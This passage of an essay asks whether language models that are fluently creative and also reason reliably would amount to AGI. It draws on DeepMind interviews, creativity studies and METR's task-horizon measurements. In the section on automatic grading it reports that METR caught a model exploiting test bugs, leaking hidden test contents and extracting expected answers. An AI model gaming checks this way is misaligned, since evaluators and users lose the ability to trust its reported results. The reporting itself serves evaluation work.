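# Would creative language models that reason reliably be artificial general intelligence?

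## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general ability, unlike a program that can only play chess. Researchers disagree about how general the ability has to be and what should count as ability. Most current discussion of AGI is about language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and that run chatbots such as ChatGPT.

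According to a common view, language models are already creative in the sense of being fluent, since they can produce twenty plots or twenty approaches to a problem in seconds. They can't yet reason through a hard problem to the end without making a mistake. On this view, a model that gained that ability would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something close to it.

People who make this argument often conflate two claims. The weak claim is that adding reliable reasoning to a creative language model moves it toward AGI. The strong claim is that a system with both fluent creativity and reliable reasoning is AGI. Someone who thinks general intelligence has a dozen ingredients can accept the weak claim, because reasoning is presumably one of them. Accepting the strong claim means believing that creativity and reliable reasoning are more or less the only ingredients.

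Fluent creativity here means quickly producing many varied, new and fitting ideas on request. Reliable reasoning means working through many steps to a correct answer nearly every time, and noticing when a step fails. A system that solves some very hard problems but fails some easy ones can reason, sometimes impressively, but not reliably.

As an argument about language models, the strong claim has four premises:

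1. Language models already have fluent creativity.
2. What they chiefly lack is reliable reasoning.
3. General intelligence needs little beyond these two.
4. Developers can join the two in one system that works across fields.

Premise 3 is the strong claim, stated in terms of what general intelligence requires. The other three premises turn it into a prediction about machines that companies are building. Premise 2 also depends on premise 3 more than it seems to. If general intelligence also needs a lasting memory or the capacity to learn on the job, and language models have neither, then premise 3 is false, and premise 2 may be false too because reasoning may not be the main thing they lack.

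Premise 4 is harder to satisfy than it looks because improving one ability can weaken the other. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, described the problem in a 2023 interview with TIME. His researchers had cut the rate of errors such as rule-breaking from 10% to 1% in Sparrow, an unreleased chatbot. He said they knew how to achieve either accuracy or creativity, and the difficulty was reducing errors without making the model less creative and lucid.

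The phrase "across fields" adds a requirement. Google DeepMind (2024) presented AlphaGeometry, which proves difficult geometry theorems. It pairs a language model with a program that deduces consequences by strict rules. The mathematician Ngô Bảo Châu commented that geometry was a sensible place to begin because a solver has few sensible moves at each step. Someone planning a clinical trial or settling a legal dispute is not limited to so few, so success in geometry supports premise 4 only a little.

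### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses the string so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the network picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the network again on the longer string. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 of these rounds.

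The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. They then train it further on example answers and ratings of answers, so that it responds to a question instead of just continuing the text. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

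The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. This randomness helps when someone wants twenty different slogans, but it can also make a sum come out wrong. It contributes to both the variety that looks like creativity and the inconsistency that makes reasoning unreliable.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. When asked for 37 times 24, an ordinary model that answers immediately has to make "888" the most likely continuation of the question alone. A reasoning model can write that 37 times 20 is 740, that 37 times 4 is 148, and that the two add up to 888. Each of these results is an easy continuation of the text before it. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) offers this as a probable explanation of why the method works. The model still only predicts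 the next token, but each intermediate step makes the right answer more likely.

Developers could get some of this behaviour by asking a model to work step by step, but training makes the model do so without being asked. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how developers built the early reasoning models, among them o1 and o3 from OpenAI and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The central method is reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a numerical reward and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more common. Some developers reward only the final answer, while others train an additional model to score every intermediate step, so that a mistake along the way lowers the reward even when the final answer is right.

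The resulting models now write words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in their working, then recheck an earlier line or try another route, which is at least the beginning of noticing when a step fails. Li and colleagues also report that these models explore more, proposing new hypotheses and pursuing alternative solutions. Some of the ideas therefore arise during the reasoning, which complicates the view that language models are already creative and only need reasoning added.

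### System 1 and System 2

Many AI researchers distinguish ordinary from reasoning models using terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, as when a person reads a facial expression. System 2 is slow and deliberate, as when someone fills in a tax return. In this comparison, an ordinary language model has only System 1, and working step by step adds System 2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends System 2 to include the tools a model can use, such as programs that look up facts, and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act.

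Li and colleagues begin their review with a version of the claim, that AI must move from System 1 to System 2 to reach human-level intelligence. They present this move as necessary but do not argue that it is sufficient, so they do not address the strong claim.

The comparison also makes premise 1 look better supported than it is. System 1 is quick judgement, which is different from having many new and fitting ideas. A person can judge a stranger in a second without ever having an original thought, and much original work is slow. Showing that a language model resembles System 1 therefore does little to show that it is creative. The models may behave like the two systems, but no one has added a second mind to the first. Both kinds of model produce their text one token at a time, which is why the 2025 survey of agentic models warns against humanising them.

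*Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025) tuned some models to answer in a quick, intuitive style and others in a slow, deliberate one. The slow models did better at arithmetic and symbolic reasoning, while the quick ones did better on common-sense questions. Accuracy shifted steadily in models tuned to points in between. More deliberation therefore doesn't always help, and even the weak claim needs the condition that the added reasoning must not damage what the model could do before. A system that chose its style to suit the task would meet this condition, and the paper presents its work as a first step toward one.

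### Who proposed it

The best-known versions of the claim came from Google DeepMind in 2023 and early 2024, before reasoning models were on sale. The laboratory's earlier work on AlphaGo explains much about them. That program beat a world champion at the board game Go by combining a neural network, which suggested promising moves, with a search that followed those moves many turns ahead. Language models could make suggestions but had no such search.

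In June 2023 Hassabis told *WIRED* about Gemini, the model his company was then building. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*, he described it as "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. He promised that the product would be better at planning and problem-solving, but he did not call the combination AGI.

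Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and is its chief AGI scientist, went further that year. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to make very capable systems behave well. Legg answered that sampling from a model amounted to "blurting out the first thing", much like System 1, and that this was not good enough. He said the system also needed a System 2 that would lay out the options, work out the likely consequences of each, and weigh them. He was talking about ethical conduct, but the same method would apply to any hard decision.

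Elsewhere in the conversation, Legg came close to the strong claim. He argued that a superb sequence predictor was "just sort of another step" away from a powerful and very general system, and that the step was to add search and a reward signal. But he did not accept the four premises as they stand. He doubted premise 1 because he thought that real creativity needs search and that the models of 2023 mostly blended what people had already written. He also named gaps that have little to do with reasoning. One was episodic memory, the human ability to learn a particular fact in a moment and still remember it the next day. He expected that developers would have to change the models' design to add it.

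Hassabis gave the fullest version of the claim in 2024. When Patel, in *Demis Hassabis*, asked whether developers might put AlphaGo's kind of search on top of a language model, he called the idea very promising. He said better large models were a "necessary, but probably insufficient component of an AGI system". He wanted to add planning like that of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned several board games purely by playing against itself. His "bet" was that the final system would combine large models with this additional planning and search. Even then, he was saying only that he thought the system would need both parts, which is a weaker claim than saying they would be enough.

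Developers have since supplied much of what Hassabis and Legg asked for. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. But in January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can take in at once, and better long-term reasoning and planning.

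A month later Hassabis gave a talk in New Delhi, which Sharma reported in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away and called existing systems "jagged intelligences" that could win Olympiad gold but still get elementary mathematics wrong if a question was phrased in a certain way. He also said creativity was one of the hardest abilities still to achieve, because finding the right question is much harder than answering it.

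By early 2026, a leading proponent of the combination doubted premise 1, thought the reasoning in premise 2 was only partly in place, and listed further requirements that count against premise 3. This is one executive's judgement from before the models of late 2026, and his list may be wrong. Still, he had seen much of the missing reasoning added to models, and the list still included memory and learning.

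### Where the term came from

Whether Hassabis's extra items belong on the list depends on what AGI means, and the term has been loose from the start. Its first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that new technology would set off an arms race, and he counted advanced AGI among the dangers. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious. His definition explicitly includes reasoning but not creativity, though a machine that could take over the planning of a battle would presumably need some creativity.

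Legg arrived at the same phrase a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates the suggestion to about 2002 and the book to 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001 and 2007.

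Goertzel was lukewarm about the name at first and came to like it well enough, though he still points out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a wholly clear idea of what intelligence is. The book's own definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system "didn't know about at the time of their creation". The last requirement makes the strong claim harder to defend, because a model with fixed weights can pick things up from the text it is given but doesn't retain them for the next user. Showing that the model is creative and reasons carefully would not settle whether this counts as learning.

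The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a slight on everyone with narrower aims. Definitions have multiplied since, and most of those relevant to the strong claim fall into four groups.

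Legg's early theoretical work treats general intelligence as success across all environments. It scores an agent on how well it does in every setting a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Burnell and colleagues hold that AGI must match the range of human mental abilities, which they divide into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 measuring how efficiently a system learns, meaning how little experience it needs to master a new skill. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR's *AGI* lists alongside other definitions, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

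## What creativity means in a language model

Whether language models already have fluent creativity, as premise 1 says, depends on what counts as creative. Most researchers call an idea or product creative if it is both original and effective. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, trace this definition to the creativity researchers Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger. Under this definition, a random string of words isn't creative because it is useless, and neither is a photocopied recipe, because it isn't new.

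Fluency is the number of ideas someone produces in a given time, whatever their quality. In the Alternative Uses Task, a standard test, people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object such as a brick. Building a house, building a wall and building a shed count as three uses, though they are nearly the same idea, and using the brick as a paperweight is more creative. Fluency can inflate a creativity score because someone who lists more uses has more chances to hit on a good one. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed research up to June 2026 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* and concluded that language models beat the average person in most comparisons on tests of this kind, but that the advantage depends partly on fluency.

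*Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier contest between people and chatbots on the Alternative Uses Task. Under the original rules, the chatbots' best answers beat people's. When the researchers gave people more time and better instructions, that lead was no longer statistically significant, though the chatbots still did better on average.

Counting a model's ideas is easier than judging their quality. Burnell and colleagues do not include creativity among their ten faculties. They point out that quality is subjective and varies between fields, especially when an output has entirely new features. They add that novelty and quality may simply be features of intelligent behaviour in general, which would make creativity hard to isolate and measure. They would instead test ingredients of creativity, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas.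 If creativity can't be separated from general intelligence, it is odd to say that a model has creativity and lacks only reasoning.

In one experiment, judgements of literary writing depended on the judge. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Judges compared the passages without knowing their source. When the models worked from a prompt, expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time, while lay judges preferred the AI. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. This is good evidence that models can write well, but not that they can write something new, because the task left little to invent. According to a companion paper, *Readers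 Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the writers' instructions included sample passages, a description of the author's style and details of what the passage should contain.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds, according to what happens to the existing space of ideas.

Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, which language models do easily. For example, they can tell a Harry Potter story as a Kanye West rap.

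Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe a recent case in theoretical physics, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified a series of expressions, found a pattern in them and proposed a new general formula. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. The result was new but did not change the rules of physics.

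Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were previously inconceivable. For about two thousand years, geometers assumed that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians dropped the assumption and found consistent geometries without it.

The third kind of creativity isn't the only real kind. Boden observed that Nobel Prizes reward ingenious problem-solving, not scientific revolutions. Premise 1 doesn't need the third kind, since fluent creativity is creativity in an ordinary sense. But a person who thinks that AGI must be capable of anything the best human minds have done will want more than premise 1 provides.

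### Good ideas that resemble one another

Fluent creativity also requires variety, which one answer can't show. In the Divergent Association Task, participants list ten words that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores how far apart the words' meanings are. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025, using 500 answers from each model. Several models beat the average person, though none matched the average of the more creative half of people. But GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, varied the words within each list while repeating many of them across lists. It put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

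*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in product ideas. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, 50 business students proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 generate another 200, half from the students' instructions and half from instructions that included six successful earlier ideas. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea by how likely they were to buy the product.

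The average rating, converted to a probability of purchase, was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for the ideas GPT-4 generated without examples, and 49.3% for those it generated with examples. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. The researchers also had a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, which did not significantly change the ratings, so writing style alone did not explain GPT-4's higher ratings. A separate panel found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel, at about 36% compared with 41% for the students' ideas.

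The larger difference was in how similar the ideas were to one another. The researchers turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored each pair of lists, with higher scores for more similar ideas. Pairs of student ideas averaged 0.22, and pairs of GPT-4 ideas generated from the same instructions averaged 0.41. Most of the gap remained after a model rewrote all 400 ideas, so the GPT-4 ideas were more alike in topic, not just in wording.

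This sameness may matter little to someone looking for one good product, because GPT-4's less varied pool contained most of the best ideas. Student ideas that were very different from all of GPT-4's also tended to get lower ratings, so the ideas it missed were poor on average. But GPT-4 and the students produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median on both novelty and purchase intent, so they were equally creative if creativity means being both new and good.

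Later models produced more varied ideas. On a scale where higher means more diverse, the students scored 0.77, the original GPT-4 0.59, and GPT-4 Turbo 0.76. A pool of ideas from four companies' models was statistically indistinguishable from the students' pool.

In page design, models still produced much less varied work than people did in October 2026. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 160 briefs for software screens. The briefs came in pairs that asked for the same kind of screen, such as account settings, for two different products. An automatic score measured how much the two designs differed, out of a maximum of 1. Human pairs averaged 0.90, and pairs from the same model averaged 0.58. The models still met most of the briefs' requirements, from 93.4% for the worst model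 to 99.2% for the best, against 98.0% for the human designs. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of the other models, but they also repeated one another most.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the gap. The human designers could look through public galleries for inspiration, while the models worked from the brief. Each model also started every design with no record of the previous one, whereas people usually remember what they have just designed and can avoid repeating it. The researchers work for Kombai, a company that makes a design tool.

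Critics also say that researchers have exaggerated how similar model answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models converge on similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the paper had compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained after the critics allowed for this, and they left open whether models really do converge in this way. The objection applies less to the studies of product ideas and page designs, because people in those studies worked from the same instructions as the models.

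Schaeffer and colleagues also found that better prompts reliably make answers more varied, though how much more seems to depend on the task. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. They then told models to write as each of those people, given details such as age, education and first language. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 75.3% of the variety of people writing without AI. Making the models' word choices more random helped up to a point. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini's answers were even more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish. Pooling different companies' models may not always work either, since *IDEAFix* (2026) found that their solutions converged on digital technology even when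 prompts had made the individual ideas more novel.

Premise 1 is therefore well supported for single ideas when models are compared with ordinary people. It is less well supported for variety, although users can recover some variety by prompting well or using several models.

### Move 37 and the case for search

Shane Legg's doubt about premise 1 would still apply even if a model's ideas were as varied as people's. He told Patel that even a new blend, such as the Harry Potter rap, only mimics the human ingenuity in the training data, and that finding the "hidden gems" requires search.

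Legg illustrated this with Move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert commentators because strong players would hardly have considered it. He said it did not come from the human games in AlphaGo's training data. The program rated the move as unlikely but plausible, then searched the possible continuations and found that the move was very strong.

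Under the two-part definition, the search established that a new move was also good. Anyone can pick an unlikely move at random, but nearly all such moves are bad. A program that only imitated human players would seldom have played Move 37, and would have had no reason to prefer it to other unlikely moves.

In the original claim, the ideas come from the language model, and reasoning makes sure that they are sound. In Legg's account, the model supplies knowledge of what is plausible, and the creative idea comes from the search. If Legg is right, premise 1 is false of a language model on its own, and premise 2 is false too, because the model lacks real creativity as well as reliable reasoning. The strong claim could still be true, since adding search might supply both, but its supporters could no longer say that developers had already made language models creative.

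If Legg is right, making language models larger should not be enough. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion weights. Larger models did better at listing ten unrelated words, but the gains shrank with size, as they did when the models wrote film synopses. This fits Legg's account but does little to confirm it, because ten words can only be so far apart in meaning and scores on the word test would eventually level off anyway.

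The evidence on reasoning is less favourable to him. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested models on five tasks that included inventing uses for objects and writing short stories. They measured each effect as the average change in score divided by the spread of the changes. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" had an effect of 1.40, while switching on reasoning in ten models had an effect of only 0.34. In Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, the ideas from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were nearly as varied as the students' ideas. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, came last because it kept proposing desk organisers.

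However, neither study tested the kind of search that Legg had in mind. AlphaGo's search could aim at winning because every game of Go has a winner. A model that thinks for longer about a short story has no comparable signal of which version is better. Beaty and colleagues screened out invalid responses and scored the rest on novelty and diversity, so a model gained little by finding an unlikely idea that was unusually good. A fairer test would pair a language model with a way to tell good ideas from bad.

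### Judging the output or the process

The studies of product ideas and page designs judged finished work, while Legg's objection is about how an idea is produced. Franceschelli and Musolesi separate these two ways of judging creativity. A functionalist judgment depends only on whether the output is new, valuable and surprising. An ontological judgment also depends on the process and the maker. They conclude that agents, language models that use tools and act in repeated steps, are creative in the functionalist sense, though not at the highest level. The agents fall short in the ontological sense because they have no motivation of their own, do not learn lastingly from what they make, and have no intentions.

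Runco takes a similar view and calls what AI produces "pseudo-creativity". Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, reply with a comparison borrowed from Richard Feynman. A jet doesn't fly the way an albatross does, but nobody calls what it does pseudo-flying. They also deny that creativity requires intent. Percy Spencer, for example, invented the microwave oven after a radar set happened to melt the chocolate bar in his pocket.

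Premise 1 concerns what models can produce, so it should be judged by their output. But how a system works can affect what it produces. A system that never learns from its own work starts each new task from the same place, which may be one reason models repeat themselves. A system with no interests of its own also needs someone else to choose the problem. Such a system can still have fluent creativity, which means producing ideas on request, but it would not meet a definition of AGI that requires a machine to run a research programme.

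### Whether models only recombine

Even if language models only recombine what humans have already written, that isn't enough to show that they are uncreative, because a great deal of human creativity is recombination too. Shakespeare, for example, borrowed most of his plots. The many people who reject premise 1 on this ground need to identify something that humans do with borrowed material and models don't.

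Evidence that a model's text is predictable does not show that the model lacks creativity. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind found that simple rules, based on which words tend to follow which, could describe 78% of a small model's word predictions on a set of children's stories. Budd and Scarfe point out that a human writer could follow similar rules for all but one word in five and still write an original story.

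Budd and Scarfe think creativity depends on understanding. A forger who has learned where the paint goes, but not how portraits work, may copy the Mona Lisa perfectly and still be unable to paint a new portrait. Budd and Scarfe call a system derivative if it pieces together existing material and fails when it has nothing similar to copy, and inspired if it understands how the ideas it borrows developed and can extend them. This makes the objection testable. A model whose good ideas come from understanding should produce them repeatedly and in unfamiliar settings, whereas a monkey that happened to type *Hamlet* could not follow it with *Macbeth*. They think language models fail this test, citing the models' brittleness and derivative output. The physics formula is evidence against that view, especially as two versions of the model arrived at it.

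Transformational creativity would separate the two more sharply, since a new space of ideas is by definition more than a rearrangement of the old one. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that language models cannot achieve it because they choose whatever is likely according to a model of human language. But they allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. Reinforcement learning can do this, since it rewards results whether or not the steps toward them resemble human writing. A long series of individually likely steps can also lead to a very unlikely conclusion. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out transformational creativity in reasoning models.

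Testing for it directly is difficult. One method gives a system examples that vary in a certain number of dimensions and checks whether it can extend them to a space with one more. But the test's designer has to specify the extra dimension, and outside simple mathematical cases, choosing it is itself the creative step. Researchers could instead train a model only on mathematics written before 1820 and see whether it proposed a geometry without the parallel postulate. They would have to keep every later hint out of the training data, and they could test only for transformations that people have already made.

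## What reliable step-by-step reasoning requires

A model that has good ideas still has to work them out correctly, and according to premise 2, this is the main thing language models can't do. People who make this claim often call the missing ability "formal reasoning", but they use the phrase to mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "formal reasoning"

Some people use "step-by-step reasoning" to mean an argument that a model writes in ordinary language and mathematical notation, as in a textbook. A reader has to judge whether each step follows. The Google DeepMind model that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote its proofs this way, and human examiners marked them.

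Logicians use a stricter standard for step-by-step reasoning. A formal language has an exact grammar and a fixed list of permitted steps, so a program can verify every line of an argument without understanding its subject. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical proofs. If Lean's checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, but the checker can't verify that the theorem written in Lean is the one the author intended.

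Others use the phrase to mean being right nearly every time over a long task, which doesn't require a formal language. An accountant who closes a company's books every month without an error is reliable in this sense. A model that needs 300 attempts to find one proof that Lean accepts is not, even though that proof is correct.

Premise 2 is about being right nearly every time, so proofs and prizes are weaker evidence for it than they seem. An outside checker can make an unreliable model's results reliable, as it did for some of the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026. Winning Olympiad gold shows that a model can complete very hard arguments, but Hassabis complained that such models still fail some easy ones.

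### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that every step succeeds is then *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, all 100 succeed about 90% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
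|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. A 1% error rate would hardly bother someone chatting with a model, but it would ruin almost every thousand-step task.

People also make mistakes often, but they still finish long jobs because they notice and fix them. The calculation above leaves out this correction. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy per step rechecks each step, catches nine in ten of its mistakes and redoes those steps. Only about one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, so the model gets 100 steps right about 90% of the time, up from 37% without checking. If it caught only half of its mistakes, it would still succeed about 60% of the time.

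Flagging a correct step as wrong does less harm than missing an error, since the model mostly loses time redoing the step. But a model can't repair every mistake it notices. For example, an agent can't take back an email it has sent to the wrong client.

The reasoning models that Li and colleagues reviewed already recheck their working, so the question is how many errors they catch. The calculation is optimistic if a model's checks tend to fail in the same places as its reasoning. A model that has misread a question will probably misread it again when it checks its answer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, expects of its employees on tasks from its daily work. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people, which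 would make them worse at catching their own errors.

### Training on answers that can be checked

Developers have made reasoning models more accurate mainly through reinforcement learning on many problems that software can grade, such as equations with known solutions and programming tasks with test suites. The grades serve as the reward.

The model can learn useful ways of working without being taught a particular one. If attempts that recheck an earlier line reach the right answer more often, they receive more reward, and the model learns to recheck more often. Training can therefore improve both quantities in the calculation, the accuracy of each step and the share of errors the model catches.

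The method works best in fields with clear answers because marking must be automatic and quick. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this training. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A person could rate the model's choices instead, but that is slow, and the model may learn what pleases the rater.

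One weakness of automatic marking is that it rewards a model for passing the check, whether or not the model has solved the problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in a test or uses a forbidden strategy. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's account before publication.

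METR thinks the prompts in its test can affect how often models cheat, so training may not be the only cause. Either way, planning such an exploit takes competent reasoning. The model was not faithful to the task in these cases, and a model that reasoned more accurately would not necessarily be more faithful.

### How long a task models can finish

METR measures reliability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, an approach it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which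 its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, with an even chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64.

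GPT-5's unreliability therefore came more from particular tasks that it could not do than from occasional mistakes on tasks that it could. Some of those tasks may simply involve many more steps for a model than for a person. In others, the model may have lacked knowledge or skill that it could not have gained by taking more care over each step. This second possibility counts against premise 2, which attributes the failures to the model's reasoning.

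Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another sign that errors don't build up steadily with task length. He reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, estimating how difficulty for a model rises with the time a task takes humans, without fixing the shape of that relationship in advance. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. If every extra minute of human work added the same risk of a fatal error, a model that completed half of all ten-minute tasks would complete about 81% of three-minute tasks and 13% of thirty-minute ones. Fithian's result means that raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

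Horizons grew quickly in 2026. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave a 50% horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that was far too low. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview tested in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

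These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos. METR had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and Cotra notes that the human times for the longest tasks were more often guessed than measured. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

Someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result would care more about the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Mythos, the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about four hours, and Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives three hours and six minutes.

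Even an 80% success rate is far from "nearly every time". METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could swing the result. METR's curve still implies one. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is four, the curve's odds of success equal 16 hours divided by the length of the task. A four-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%, and odds of 99 to 1 require a task of about ten minutes. With the lower figure for the 80% horizon, the 99% horizon is about four minutes.

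Those minutes deserve little weight. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. When a model improves on the hardest tasks, the curve can flatten, which lowers the model's 80% horizon even if it gets no worse at anything. The ten-minute figure also falls in the range where Fithian found that task length hardly matters. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the ones it measures, but starting from far shorter tasks.

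METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Around the time of GPT-5's release, a forum post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggested that the recent acceleration was plausibly a one-off. Its argument was that developers had been rapidly scaling up training on checkable answers, and that this source of extra speed would run out once such training used as much computation as the original training on text. The title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), indicates that progress had not stalled a year later, whatever was driving it.

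### Reliability in everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with precise instructions and results that software can score. Most jobs are messier, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

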